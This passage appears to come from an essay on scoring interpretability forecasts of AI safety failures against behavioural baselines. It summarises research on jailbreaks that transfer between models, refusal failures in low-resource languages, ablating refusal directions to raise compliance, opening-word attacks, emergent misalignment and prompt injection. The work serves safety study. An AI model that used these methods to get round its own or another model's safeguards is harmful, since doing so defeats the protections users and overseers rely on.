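Some researchers already score forecasts of safety failures in this way. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict from training data whether a model will become misaligned. It reports Brier scores on 426 test cases, each a combination of a model, a dataset and a type of misbehaviour, and estimates margins of error by repeatedly resampling those cases. An analyst who uses activations needs to beat forecasts like these, which are based on training data.

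### What has to be in the record

All 20 of the analyst's forecasts were of failure, so a reader can't tell from them whether she can distinguish settings where safety will fail from those where it will hold, or is just repeating that models fail. Suppose she adds 20 settings where she expects safety to hold, giving each a 0.1 chance of failure. If only two of them fail, her Brier score over all 40 is 0.13. The rival, who still gives every setting a 0.7 chance, scores 0.31, so her skill is 0.58. If 16 of the added settings fail, her score is 0.41 against his 0.17, and her skill is −1.4.

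*Alignment Forecasting* also reports the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-failure. Computing it requires both failures and non-failures. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Adding settings where safety holds can also mislead if those settings are too easy. In 1884 J. P. Finley published results from experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy 1996) recounts that he reported more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. But tornadoes are rare, and nearly all of his correct forecasts were that there wouldn't be one. Someone who said "no tornado" every time would also have been right almost always. Finley's forecasts did improve on random chance, but by only 36% according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page of worked examples from an Australian weather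 research centre. The 95% figure doesn't show whether there was an improvement or how large it was.

The skill score removes this problem only if the reference forecaster uses what is already common knowledge. Suppose the analyst's first 20 settings were languages with little text online, and the 20 she added were languages with plenty. A colleague with no access to the activations could have predicted failure with probability 0.8 for each language in the first group and 0.1 for each in the second. If 16 languages in the first group and 2 in the second failed, he would have scored 0.125. The analyst's score of 0.13 gives her a skill of 0.58 relative to a forecaster who said 0.7 for every language, but slightly below zero relative to this colleague.

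JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group on weather forecasting, lists the usual reference forecasts as random chance, climatology and persistence. Climatology is the long-run average, which corresponds to a base rate. Persistence means forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. For a new AI model, it means forecasting that whatever made the last model fail will make this one fail too. An analyst should name her reference before the test, because afterwards she could choose the one that makes her predictions look best.

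She must also publish every forecast. If she leaves out three of the four misses in her original record of 20, she reports 16 failures out of 17, a hit rate of 94%. Her Brier score falls to 0.057, the rival's score on the same 17 settings is 0.114, and her skill rises from zero to 0.5. The likelihood ratio changes even more, from about 0.7 over all 20 outcomes, which slightly favours the rival, to about 19 in her favour over the 17 she reports. Both figures multiply the ratios for the individual outcomes, treating them as independent.

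This can happen even when a researcher is honest. She may blame a failed forecast on a bad translation or a faulty test and quietly drop it, without checking her successes for similar faults. If ten teams each make a forecast and only the teams that were right write a paper, the published record will be misleading even though every paper in it is honest. A researcher can fairly leave out cases if she gives a reason unrelated to whether the forecast was right. *Alignment Forecasting*, for example, leaves out test cases where a provider's content filter blocked the model's answers, since there was nothing to score.

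### How well one model's failures predict another's

Until recently, nobody had measured how well a persistence forecast works for jailbreaks when the next model comes from a separate pretraining run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) does so for small models. Chang and colleagues started with 75 publicly released one-billion-parameter models, which came from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text). The three runs differed only in their random seed, which set the model's starting weights and the order in which it saw the text. Chang and colleagues then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

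They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public benchmarks, and used an automatic judge to label the refusals. This gave each model a non-refusal rate on every prompt. To compare two models, they correlated the models' rates across all the prompts and corrected for the noise of having only 20 responses per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of rates rose and fell together exactly.

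| What the two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates | A prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other | A lead of 10–20 points for one attack over another is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data recipe, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A prompt "reliably breaks" a model if the model fails to refuse in at least nine of every ten attempts. In all 25 data recipes, models from the same run agreed most on which prompts did this, and models from different recipes agreed least. Retraining with a new seed had a large effect on which prompts worked, and changing the data as well added far less. To test whether the seed was responsible, the researchers repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, changing only the hardware and software. The new models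 agreed with the original at about 0.84, only a little above the figure for separate runs. Tiny differences in how the chips did their arithmetic were apparently enough to produce a model with different weaknesses.

Chang and colleagues draw lessons for benchmarks and red-teaming, but the implications for interpretability described here are a further inference that they don't make. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one model's rates that a straight-line forecast from the other could account for. That share is about 66% for two runs on the same data and about 61% for models trained on different data. So someone who predicted the new model's non-refusal rates from the old model's, without understanding either model, could have a skill of about 0.6 over someone who gave every prompt the average rate. Because "what broke the last model will break this one" is already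 a good forecast, interpretability deserves very little credit for making it. An analyst who gives 0.9 to a prompt that reliably broke the previous run achieves a ratio of only 0.9/0.61, or about 1.5, if she is right.

Two copies of the same run share about 97% of the variation. The difference between 66% and 97% is specific to the run, and neither the training data nor an earlier run's failures would have revealed it, so internal measurements could help predict it. The most effective of the study's 91 attack templates was still the most effective after a new pretraining run in only 27% of pairs, so a method that could identify the new most effective template in advance would be valuable. Most of what remains to be predicted is a matter of degree, because for two runs on the same data, only about 0.2% of prompts reliably broke one model while the other reliably refused them.

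Chang and colleagues also looked for the source of these differences inside the models. For pairs of separate runs on the same data, they compared each model's reading on its own refusal direction, prompt by prompt. The model with the weaker reading tended to refuse less. The difference in readings, taken at a layer and text position fixed in advance, correlated at 0.575 with the difference in refusal across 72 pairs from 24 data recipes. They then edited one model as it ran so that its reading on each prompt matched the other's. This raised the agreement between the two models' patterns of failure about half the way (0.492) from the level typical of separate runs to the level typical of copies of one run. Giving it the other model's readings for the wrong prompts reduced the agreement. The editing experiment covered 12 pairings of models from a single data recipe.

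These results suggest that the readings contain the kind of information a persistence forecast lacks. But the researchers took the readings from finished models, on the same prompts whose outcomes they wanted to explain, so they could simply have let the models answer. A forecast from the base model, before safety training, would be more useful, and Chang and colleagues tried this too. They registered the hypothesis that measurements on the base model would predict what was distinctive about its later failures. The result was 0.014, below the thresholds they had set, and its margin of error included zero.

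Their baseline comes from a single family of small models, with a billion parameters, although the pattern also appeared at 150 and 300 million. The prompts were existing jailbreaks, so the study doesn't show how well failures in one new language or tool predict failures in another. The automatic judge often mistook refusals for compliance, and an audit of its labels lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. Two of the researchers labelled four models' responses by hand. With these labels, copies of the same run still agreed more closely than separate runs did, but the gap was 0.156, compared with 0.203 with the judge's labels.

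The most important limit is that both models in each comparison had the same safety training. When the researchers replaced the safety data, agreement was only 0.558 for models from the same pretraining run and 0.470 for models from separate runs. They had wrongly predicted that models from the same run would still agree more after this change than models from separate runs with unchanged safety data. If a developer revises the safety training between versions, the last model's failures may therefore be a much poorer guide than 0.811 suggests, and internal measurements could add more. An analyst should also measure the persistence baseline on the models she is writing about rather than borrow it from this study.

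The factors that affect how often a model breaks differ from those that affect which prompts break it. The data recipe accounted for about half of the variation in the average rate, though with a wide margin of error. Even so, a single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked the recipes in the wrong order 23% of the time. A base rate taken from one earlier model contains this error, so an analyst who beats it by two or three points may only have been lucky.

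### Showing that a result was unexpected

Before running the full study, Chang and colleagues predicted in writing that changing the data recipe would matter at least as much as changing the seed. Changing the recipe mattered about a fifth as much. That failed prediction is better evidence that their finding was new than anything they could have said afterwards, because people who know a result tend to think they would have expected it.

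Before running her test, an analyst can search for earlier behavioural reports of the failure in papers, developers' safety reports and public posts by people who try to break models. She then publishes the date, the search terms and the closest match, and uses the match to judge how much she can claim. The search can't show that a result was surprising, though, since people don't publish everything they expect.

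DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, propose that social scientists collect forecasts of a study's result before running it, and then compare the result with the average expert forecast rather than with the usual assumption of no effect. If the experts were wrong, nobody can dismiss the finding as obvious. The three researchers set up a website to collect these forecasts. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, a research team posts a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and other researchers, or sometimes policymakers and members of the public, predict the outcome.

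The same method would suit interpretability. The analyst would give the respondents a description of the model, its published refusal rates and the planned test, but not her measurements of the activations. Their average forecast could then serve as the rival's probability in the likelihood ratio. If 30 researchers gave the failure an average probability of 0.35, she gave it 0.9, and it occurred, the ratio would be about 2.6 in her favor. She needs to collect the forecasts before the result is public, and she shouldn't rely on her own surprise instead. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. Researchers discovered this by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). The accident shows that they weren't looking for it, but only forecasts from other researchers can show whether the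 field would have expected it.

Social science offers some evidence on whom to ask for predictions. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort at a task. The average forecast was quite accurate and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations, higher academic rank or more experience in the field did no better than other experts, and experts overall were no better than non-experts at ranking the incentives. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied all 100 projects posted on a forecasting website between 2020 and 2024, with more than 53,000 forecasts and results for 66 projects. The average forecast was again informative, but forecasters overestimated the size of effects, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate.

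These findings are a reason to average many forecasts rather than quote one eminent researcher who says she was astonished. They also suggest caution about what counts as a surprise. If AI researchers overestimate effects, as forecasters in social science do, a failure rate well below their average forecast may reflect that habit rather than anything remarkable about the model. Accuracy in forecasting the effects of incentives may not carry over to forecasts about neural networks, but an analyst could measure a group's accuracy by polling it repeatedly.

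A result may be absent from the literature and still follow from a general idea that everyone in the field knows. An obvious example of such an idea is mismatched generalization, the gap between what pretraining and safety training cover. *Jailbroken* proposed it in 2023 along with competing objectives, the hypothesis that a model's training to be helpful can override its training to be safe. The researchers arrived at both by thinking about how developers train chat models, without access to the models' weights or activations.

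Even so, the hypotheses led the researchers to new failures. Attacks based on them succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tested against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the leading models, and outperformed attacks found by trial and error. The researchers didn't look at 317 of the prompts until they had collected the data, so they could not have tailored the attacks to them. They also argued that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem, and might make mismatched generalization worse if developers didn't extend safety training to match. Researchers were still testing the hypothesis three years later. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, uses it to explain why a model that resists several kinds of attack separately may fail to resist them in combination.

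This sets a high standard for an interpretability forecast that safety will fail in some unusual setting. Anyone who has read *Jailbroken* would already give such a failure a probability of perhaps 0.7 or 0.8 if the model is capable in that setting and its safety training probably didn't cover it. But the hypothesis gives no failure rate, doesn't rank equally unfamiliar settings, and doesn't identify the settings to which safety training will carry over anyway, as it sometimes does between languages. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hypothesis prominent but adds that the specific reasons safeguards fail under particular attacks remain poorly understood.

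An analyst can therefore gain the most credit when she disagrees with the baseline forecast. Suppose a baseline based on mismatched generalization gives a model an 80% chance of failing in an unfamiliar format, but her measurements lead her to give it a 90% chance of staying safe. If the model stays safe, the likelihood ratio in her favor is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If she had correctly forecast failure instead, the ratio would have been at most 1/0.8 = 1.25, even if she had been certain.

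## Explanations of failures that were already known

An analyst who explains a failure that others have already reported can't earn credit for predicting it by disagreeing with the baseline forecast, because everyone knows the outcome. Much of the interpretability research on safety failures explains failures that were already known. The largest group of these studies concerns languages, and their dates show how long the failure was public before anyone explained it.

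### From the first reports to the first accounts

Researchers call a language low-resource if little text in it is available for training models. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (October 2023) reported that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (October 2023) reported that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to nearly half of unsafe requests in languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, compared with less than 1% in English. Combining several low-resource languages raised the success rate to about 79%. The rate stayed below 15% for languages with more text.

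Neither result required examining the models' internals. The first paper's researchers also automatically generated safety-training examples in many languages, and ChatGPT produced much less unsafe content after training on them. So by the end of 2023, both the pattern and a possible remedy were public.

Mechanistic accounts followed about eighteen months later. Verma and Bharadwaj published *The Hidden Space of Safety* in April 2025. The next month, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) published *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and gave them to small open models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba, a West African language. Google's Gemma 2 was safer but still complied with 56.6%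 of the requests in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues then computed a refusal direction from English prompts and ablated it while the models answered in other languages, which raised compliance in every language. Ablating directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai also raised compliance, to around 90% or more in every language where the model had previously refused reliably. Adding a direction lowered compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma's compliance fell to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

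If one mechanism controls refusal in every language, it is puzzling that models refuse so much less in some of them. Wang and colleagues' answer is that the models don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones clearly enough to trigger the mechanism. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let *a* be the average distance from its activations to those of other prompts of the same kind (harmful or harmless), and *b* the average distance to those of the other kind. The prompt's score is

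*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and the average over all prompts is close to 1 for two tight groups far apart and close to 0 for groups that overlap. English had the highest score in every model. In Llama it scored 0.50, while German, Thai and Chinese scored between 0.22 and 0.24. The harmful requests that Llama and the other models answered lay between the two groups.

Another experiment used the average difference in activations between harmful requests that a model answered and those it refused. Adding this difference to the activations for refused requests prevented 20% to 70% of the refusals. Subtracting it from the activations for answered requests restored refusal for nearly all of them.

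### Does the model miss the harm, or fail to act on it?

A model that answers a harmful request may not have recognized the harm, or may have recognized it and failed to refuse. The response alone doesn't show which happened. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to distinguish the two. They extended Wang and colleagues' prompts to 23 languages and tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones. They seldom refused harmless requests in either group.

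Aziz and colleagues computed a single direction from the ten high-resource languages combined. Ablating it nearly eliminated refusal in Qwen and cut the refusal rate to below 15% in the other two models. They then used the AUROC to measure how well the same direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in the remaining languages. The AUROC here is the chance that a harmful prompt has a higher reading along the direction than a harmless one. It was above 0.85 for most languages, including several in which the model usually complied with harmful requests. The models' activations therefore differed between harmful and harmless requests, but the readings for harmful requests were lower in low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the level at which the models refuse. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and more of it had to be added for low-resource languages.

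Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that this test was too easy. The harmless prompts were plainly harmless and worded differently from the harmful ones, so a classifier could have sorted them by style. They trained a probe on English and applied it to nine other languages, first with easy prompts of this kind and then with XSTest, a collection in which harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a computer program, resemble harmful ones. On Qwen, switching to XSTest lowered the AUROC from 1.000 to 0.993 in French, from 0.991 to 0.786 in Swahili, and from 0.977 to 0.561 in Amharic, which is little better than guessing. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, showed the same pattern.

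The objection is serious, but the experiment has problems. Switching to XSTest changed the harmful prompts as well as the harmless ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harder harmless prompts. The paper also describes its 200 "harmful" XSTest prompts as safe requests, although the corresponding prompts in XSTest are unsafe.

Poor translation is another possible cause of the drop. To check for it, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely the characters matched the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese scored almost the same, yet the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This is good evidence that generally poor translation did not cause the drop. But the meaning of an XSTest prompt can depend on one word, and mistranslating that word would barely change the overall similarity score.

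Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) report in *Minionese* that models sometimes recognize harm but comply anyway, and sometimes fail to recognize it. They paired 385 harmful requests with harmless ones of the same structure and length, translated them into 17 other languages, and tested Llama, Qwen and Aya. Llama complied with about 8% of the harmful requests in the highest-resource group of languages and more than 70% in the two lowest groups. In the second-lowest group, which includes Turkish and Hindi, probes still detected harm well even where the models often complied. They conclude that the models recognized the harm but the signal was too weak to cause a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, probe performance fell towards chance in the later layers, which suggests that recognition itself had failed. Aziz and colleagues found no such collapse in Yoruba, perhaps because their harmless prompts were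 easier to distinguish from the harmful ones.

The evidence for this two-part account is correlational, since Ifebi and colleagues analysed stored activations and didn't change them while the models were answering. One result also fits the account poorly. If refusal fails because the harm signal reaching it is too weak, languages with stronger harm signals should have stronger refusal signals. Across languages, the correlation between the two was +0.53 in Qwen, but −0.68 in Llama and −0.79 in Aya.

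*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* even calls the shared direction into question. The researchers compared the English refusal direction **r**ₑₙ with the corresponding direction **r**ₗ in each of four African languages, and calculated how much of the first was present in the second:

retained share = (**r**ₑₙ · **r**ₗ) / (**r**ₑₙ · **r**ₑₙ).

In most combinations of language and model, the share was below 10%, and in several it was negative. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at 27%. Wang and colleagues had found nearly parallel directions, but most of their languages had far more training text. Before computing each language's direction, they had also discarded harmful prompts that a model wasn't inclined to refuse, which may have made the directions look more alike.

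All of these accounts fit the pattern that was public in 2023, so that pattern isn't evidence for one account over another. Their evidence is also narrower than the number of papers suggests, because they rely on a handful of small models from 2024 and most of them draw harmful requests from the same English collection.

### Safety features tied to a language

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine the problem at every layer of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, in eight languages. At each layer they selected the five features that best indicated a harmful response and the five that best indicated the language of the prompt. They then measured how closely the two sets aligned, which they called entanglement, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction). Entanglement was high in the late layers of Llama and Qwen but low in Gemma.

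Removing the five harm features in Hindi had these effects:

| Model | Entanglement | Harmful responses, before and after | Responses rated highly fluent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.518 | 27.2% → 8.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 0.541 | 50.9% → 19.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma | 0.041 | 10.9% → 7.5% | 95.4% |

Llama and Qwen also drifted out of Hindi, but Gemma didn't. In another experiment, Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced harm features for Vietnamese with those for Chinese. In Llama, where the two sets were almost unrelated, the replies stayed in Vietnamese. In Qwen, where their similarity was 0.809, the share of lines in Vietnamese dropped by 61 percentage points. When they instead chose features unrelated to language, Qwen kept to Vietnamese, but harmful responses fell by only 2.4 points rather than 4.0. This control is good evidence that entanglement causes the damage.

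Upadhyaya and Sikdar say that entanglement "predicts" the side effects of a safety intervention, which is different from predicting the languages in which safety will fail. They checked this on a second set of prompts in four languages, using the features they had already selected. The side effects were generally larger in more entangled languages, although they were smaller in Vietnamese than in Chinese, which was less entangled. They also propose entanglement as an audit that a developer could run before release without generating any text. But choosing the harm features required labelled responses from the model in each language, so the developer would already know how often the model failed.

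### Opening words and bad characters

In July 2023, *Jailbroken* described attacks that get a model to begin its answer agreeably. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* explained why these attacks work in a paper published in June 2024. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions and found that safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few output tokens. A model that gets past those tokens without refusing tends to continue answering.

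This finding explained several attacks that researchers had reported separately, including some that undo a model's safety training with a little fine-tuning. It also suggested a repair. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, and it became much more resistant to attacks that manipulate the opening words of its answers. However, the central comparison used only the models' output probabilities, so it is doubtful that interpretability deserves credit for the explanation.

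The second case is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025). After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, it gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions.

Four months later, OpenAI researchers proposed a mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after the bad training, and found features associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening one of these features made an ordinary model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. The explanation applied to several kinds of bad training data. The researchers suggested that the feature might serve as an early warning, and others have since used related directions,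 called persona vectors, to forecast the effects of training data.

| Failure | First behavioural report | Mechanistic account | Consequence named but not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker refusal in low-resource languages | October 2023 | April 2025 (Verma and Bharadwaj), then May 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | Wang and colleagues: separating harmful and harmless prompts more clearly should make refusal more reliable |
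| The same | The same | June 2026 (Aziz and colleagues) | None for their main repair, which they tested |
| The same | The same | July 2026 (Ifebi and colleagues) | Strengthening refusal along secondary directions may weaken safety outside English |
| The same | The same | August 2026 (Upadhyaya and Sikdar) | Transferring safety between languages may work better at layers where they share more features |
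| The same | The same | September 2026 (Balani and Panda) | Splitting words into fewer tokens may preserve more of the harm signal |
| Attacks on a model's opening words | July 2023 | June 2024 (Qi and colleagues) | None for the main repair, which they tested |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | June 2025 (OpenAI researchers) | A persona feature might give early warning in new training runs |

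Almost everything in the last column is about repairs, and no entry specifies a language, model or setting in which safety will fail. Balani and Panda do say in advance how they would interpret one experiment. If adding the English harmfulness direction restores the separation between hard prompts in a low-resource language, the signal was present but weak. If it doesn't, particularly in Amharic, the model probably lacks the representation.

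### What an explanation can establish

Wang and colleagues' interventions worked both ways, which is strong evidence that the mechanism helps cause refusal. It is harder to show that a weak signal along the refusal direction caused the original failure, because a large enough push towards refusal will make a model refuse almost anything. Aziz and colleagues observed this when they adapted an existing steering method to low-resource languages. Llama then refused at least 83% of harmful requests in each language, but also at least 79% of harmless ones.

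They therefore scored repairs by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Their own repair applies a classifier to each prompt's activations, then adds the harmfulness direction if it classifies the prompt as harmful and removes the direction otherwise. After they calibrated the classifier on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, average selectivity across the three models was 54.5 points, compared with about 34 for the unmodified models. This improvement suggests that the direction carries information the unmodified models were not using.

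The explanation also helped sort the remaining failures. In Gemma, 94% occurred because the classifier mistook a harmful prompt for a harmless one. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier was right and the repair had added the direction. A better threshold would fix most of Gemma's failures but few of Qwen's, which nobody could have learned from the refusal rates alone.

None of this shows that anyone would have foreseen the failure. Without the refusal rates, the readings would have supported conflicting conclusions. Llama's separation score for German was less than half its score for English, which might have alarmed a developer, yet Llama complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. An AUROC above 0.85 might have reassured the same developer about languages in which the model usually complied. Researchers who already know the refusal rates can explain why each reading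 was misleading, but a forecaster would have had to decide beforehand which one to trust.

### Ranking languages that an account was not built on

Defenders of these studies can fairly reply that an explanation earns predictive credit if it correctly ranks languages or models that weren't used to build it, even if the failure rates were already public. Such a result would be use-novel. None of the studies set out to rank failures this way, but Wang and colleagues give separation scores and compliance rates for five languages, which allows a rough check.

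| Language | Llama: separation | Llama: compliance | Qwen: separation | Qwen: compliance | Gemma: separation | Gemma: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.39 | 9.6% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.24 | 13.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.20 | 14.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.21 | 21.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.29 | 74.0% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

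In Gemma, the unrounded separation scores put all five languages in the right order. In Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the second-best separation score but by far the highest compliance. Wang and colleagues say the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the separation is poor. That may be correct, but it explains after the fact why the score was misleading.

A much simpler method, which needs no access to the model, does better. Aziz and colleagues group languages by their share of a large public collection of web text, which places English, German and Chinese in the high group, Thai in the middle and Yoruba at the bottom. In Gemma and Qwen, compliance rises from the high group to the middle and from the middle to the bottom. The only error is in Llama, where Chinese has a slightly higher compliance rate than Thai.

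The Swahili result is more encouraging. Ifebi and colleagues placed Swahili in their second-lowest resource group, but in all three models its separation was well below that of the other languages in the group. Qwen complied with 96% of harmful requests in Swahili and Aya with 95%. A forecast based on separation would have marked Swahili as unusually risky, while one based on resource group would not. But Ifebi and colleagues noticed the match after they had all the results, and a single outlier doesn't show that separation would rank other languages correctly.

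Balani and Panda reversed the direction of explanation, using a language's resource level to account for the loss of separation inside the model. Both their paper and *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* measured activations, not refusals, so neither could test a ranking of failures.

Aziz and colleagues came closest to a test on new languages. They built one version of their repair using data from only the ten high-resource languages, then applied it unchanged to the six low-resource ones. Selectivity improved in all six for both Qwen, where the average rose from 15.3 to 38.6 points, and Gemma, where it rose from 60.1 to 75.6. In Llama it got worse in five of the six, and the average fell from 26.6 to 19.0. The repair therefore succeeded on languages outside the original analysis in two of the three models, but they didn't use the activations to forecast which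 languages would need it most.

Refusal rates differ enough among low-resource languages to make such a forecast possible. Qwen refused 41.4% of harmful requests in Sinhala, 22.9% in Swahili and only 4.4% in Amharic, although Sinhala and Amharic belong to the same resource group. Published readings for Qwen cover Swahili and Amharic, and they support different forecasts. Balani and Panda's probe separated hard prompts better in Swahili than in Amharic, which matches the order of the refusal rates. The retained share of the English refusal direction was about −1% in both languages, which would have suggested no difference. Ranking two languages correctly is weak evidence, since a random guess would be right half the time.

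## Searches for failures guided by a mechanism

The language studies began with failures that other people had reported. A mechanism-guided search can find failures that nobody had seen before, but these don't necessarily count as predictions. A researcher who tries many candidates and keeps the ones that work has shown only that failures exist, not that the internal finding helped her locate them. A search with no theory behind it will also succeed if it goes on long enough.

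### One success among many tries

If each candidate has a probability *p* of making the model fail, and the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* candidates works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that one try works | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

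Suppose that 2% of wordings chosen without any internal measurement get past a model's safety training, and that an analyst's readings of the refusal direction raise the rate to 6%. Her method is useful because it triples the success rate. But after 100 tries she has a 99.8% chance of at least one success, and someone without the readings has an 87% chance. If she reports only that her method found a working prompt, the likelihood ratio in its favour is 0.998/0.867, or about 1.15. If she reports that exactly 6 of her 100 tries worked, the ratio is about 15. The ratio is higher only because she also reported the 94 wordings that failed.

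In practice, candidate prompts are seldom independent, since fifty small variations on one wording tend to succeed or fail together. Many searches are also adaptive, so the searcher revises a failed candidate based on the model's answer and tries again. Her success rate can then rise even if her theory of the mechanism is wrong, because she is learning from the model's answers.

### Baseballs, labels and line lengths

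Some early examples come from image classifiers. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes a way to map what the network InceptionV1 had learned to recognize. The researchers ran a million images through the network, took one activation from each, and laid the activations out on a flat map with similar ones close together. They divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture of what each average represented. They also estimated which of the network's categories each cell supported.

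A person can use such a map to compare two categories. Patches showing windows supported both "fireboat" and "streetcar", while patches showing water helped distinguish the two. The same kind of inspection exposed an association between baseballs and great white sharks. Adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale could make the network classify the whale as a great white shark.

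Someone would be unlikely to try a baseball on a whale without a reason, so the map probably did help. But the example is weaker evidence about maps in general if the researchers had many places to look. InceptionV1 has 1,000 categories, which makes 999,000 ways to turn one category into another. If only one in 10,000 of these had an odd association of this kind, there would still be about a hundred to find. One striking case can't show how often an association on the map leads to a misclassification. The researchers acknowledge that they cherry-picked their illustrations for the fireboat comparison.

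A second well-known example involves written labels. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This suggested that a label might override the object it was attached to, and CLIP did identify an apple as an iPod when it had a handwritten note reading "iPod" stuck to it. The prediction covered labels in general, which made it easier to test than one about a single odd pair, because anyone could stick many labels on many objects and count the errors. They could also have done this without looking inside CLIP, so the neurons contributed only the idea for the test.

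Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used a mechanism they had identified in a language model to find a failure. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute the length of the current line. Gurnee and colleagues found that its activations move along a curve as the number of characters grows. Attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, transform this curve to estimate how much room is left on the line. The researchers confirmed parts of this account by intervening on the activations.

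They also used the attention patterns to derive what they call "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count. These are stronger evidence for the mechanism than the baseball example. Few people would have had any prior reason to expect a particular string to upset line breaking, so the behavioural baseline would have given each one a low probability. The account also implies that sequences that draw more attention away from the true start of the line should disrupt the count more. How strongly the illusions support the account therefore also depends on whether the attention patterns showed which sequences would be harmless.

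*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) looked for the same structure in another model and found a helix-like curve, with two dimensions that rotate as the count rises and a third that increases almost steadily. This finding bears on Lee and colleagues' requirement that a mechanism be found more than once. The illusions may not carry over, however, because a model can count in a similar way but make errors on different strings.

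### Text that imitates a trusted source

A more ambitious claim concerns prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as if it had more authority. A chat model receives one stream of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier reasoning and any web pages it has fetched. Markers called role tags separate these parts. Developers train the model to obey the user and to treat a fetched page as information only. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer who wrote a passage mainly from how it is written, and much less from the tag.

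Testing this requires a measure of the role that a model assigns to a passage. For each model, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of neutral web text and made five versions of each passage, using a different set of tags for every version (for system instructions, the user, the model's reasoning, its answers, and tool output). They then trained a probe to identify the tags from the model's activations. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could learn only how the tags affected the activations. In ordinary conversations, tags and style go together, so a probe trained on them might learn that questions come from users instead of learning about the tags.

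For any token, the probe gives a probability for each role. Writing *h* for the token's activation, the two that matter most are

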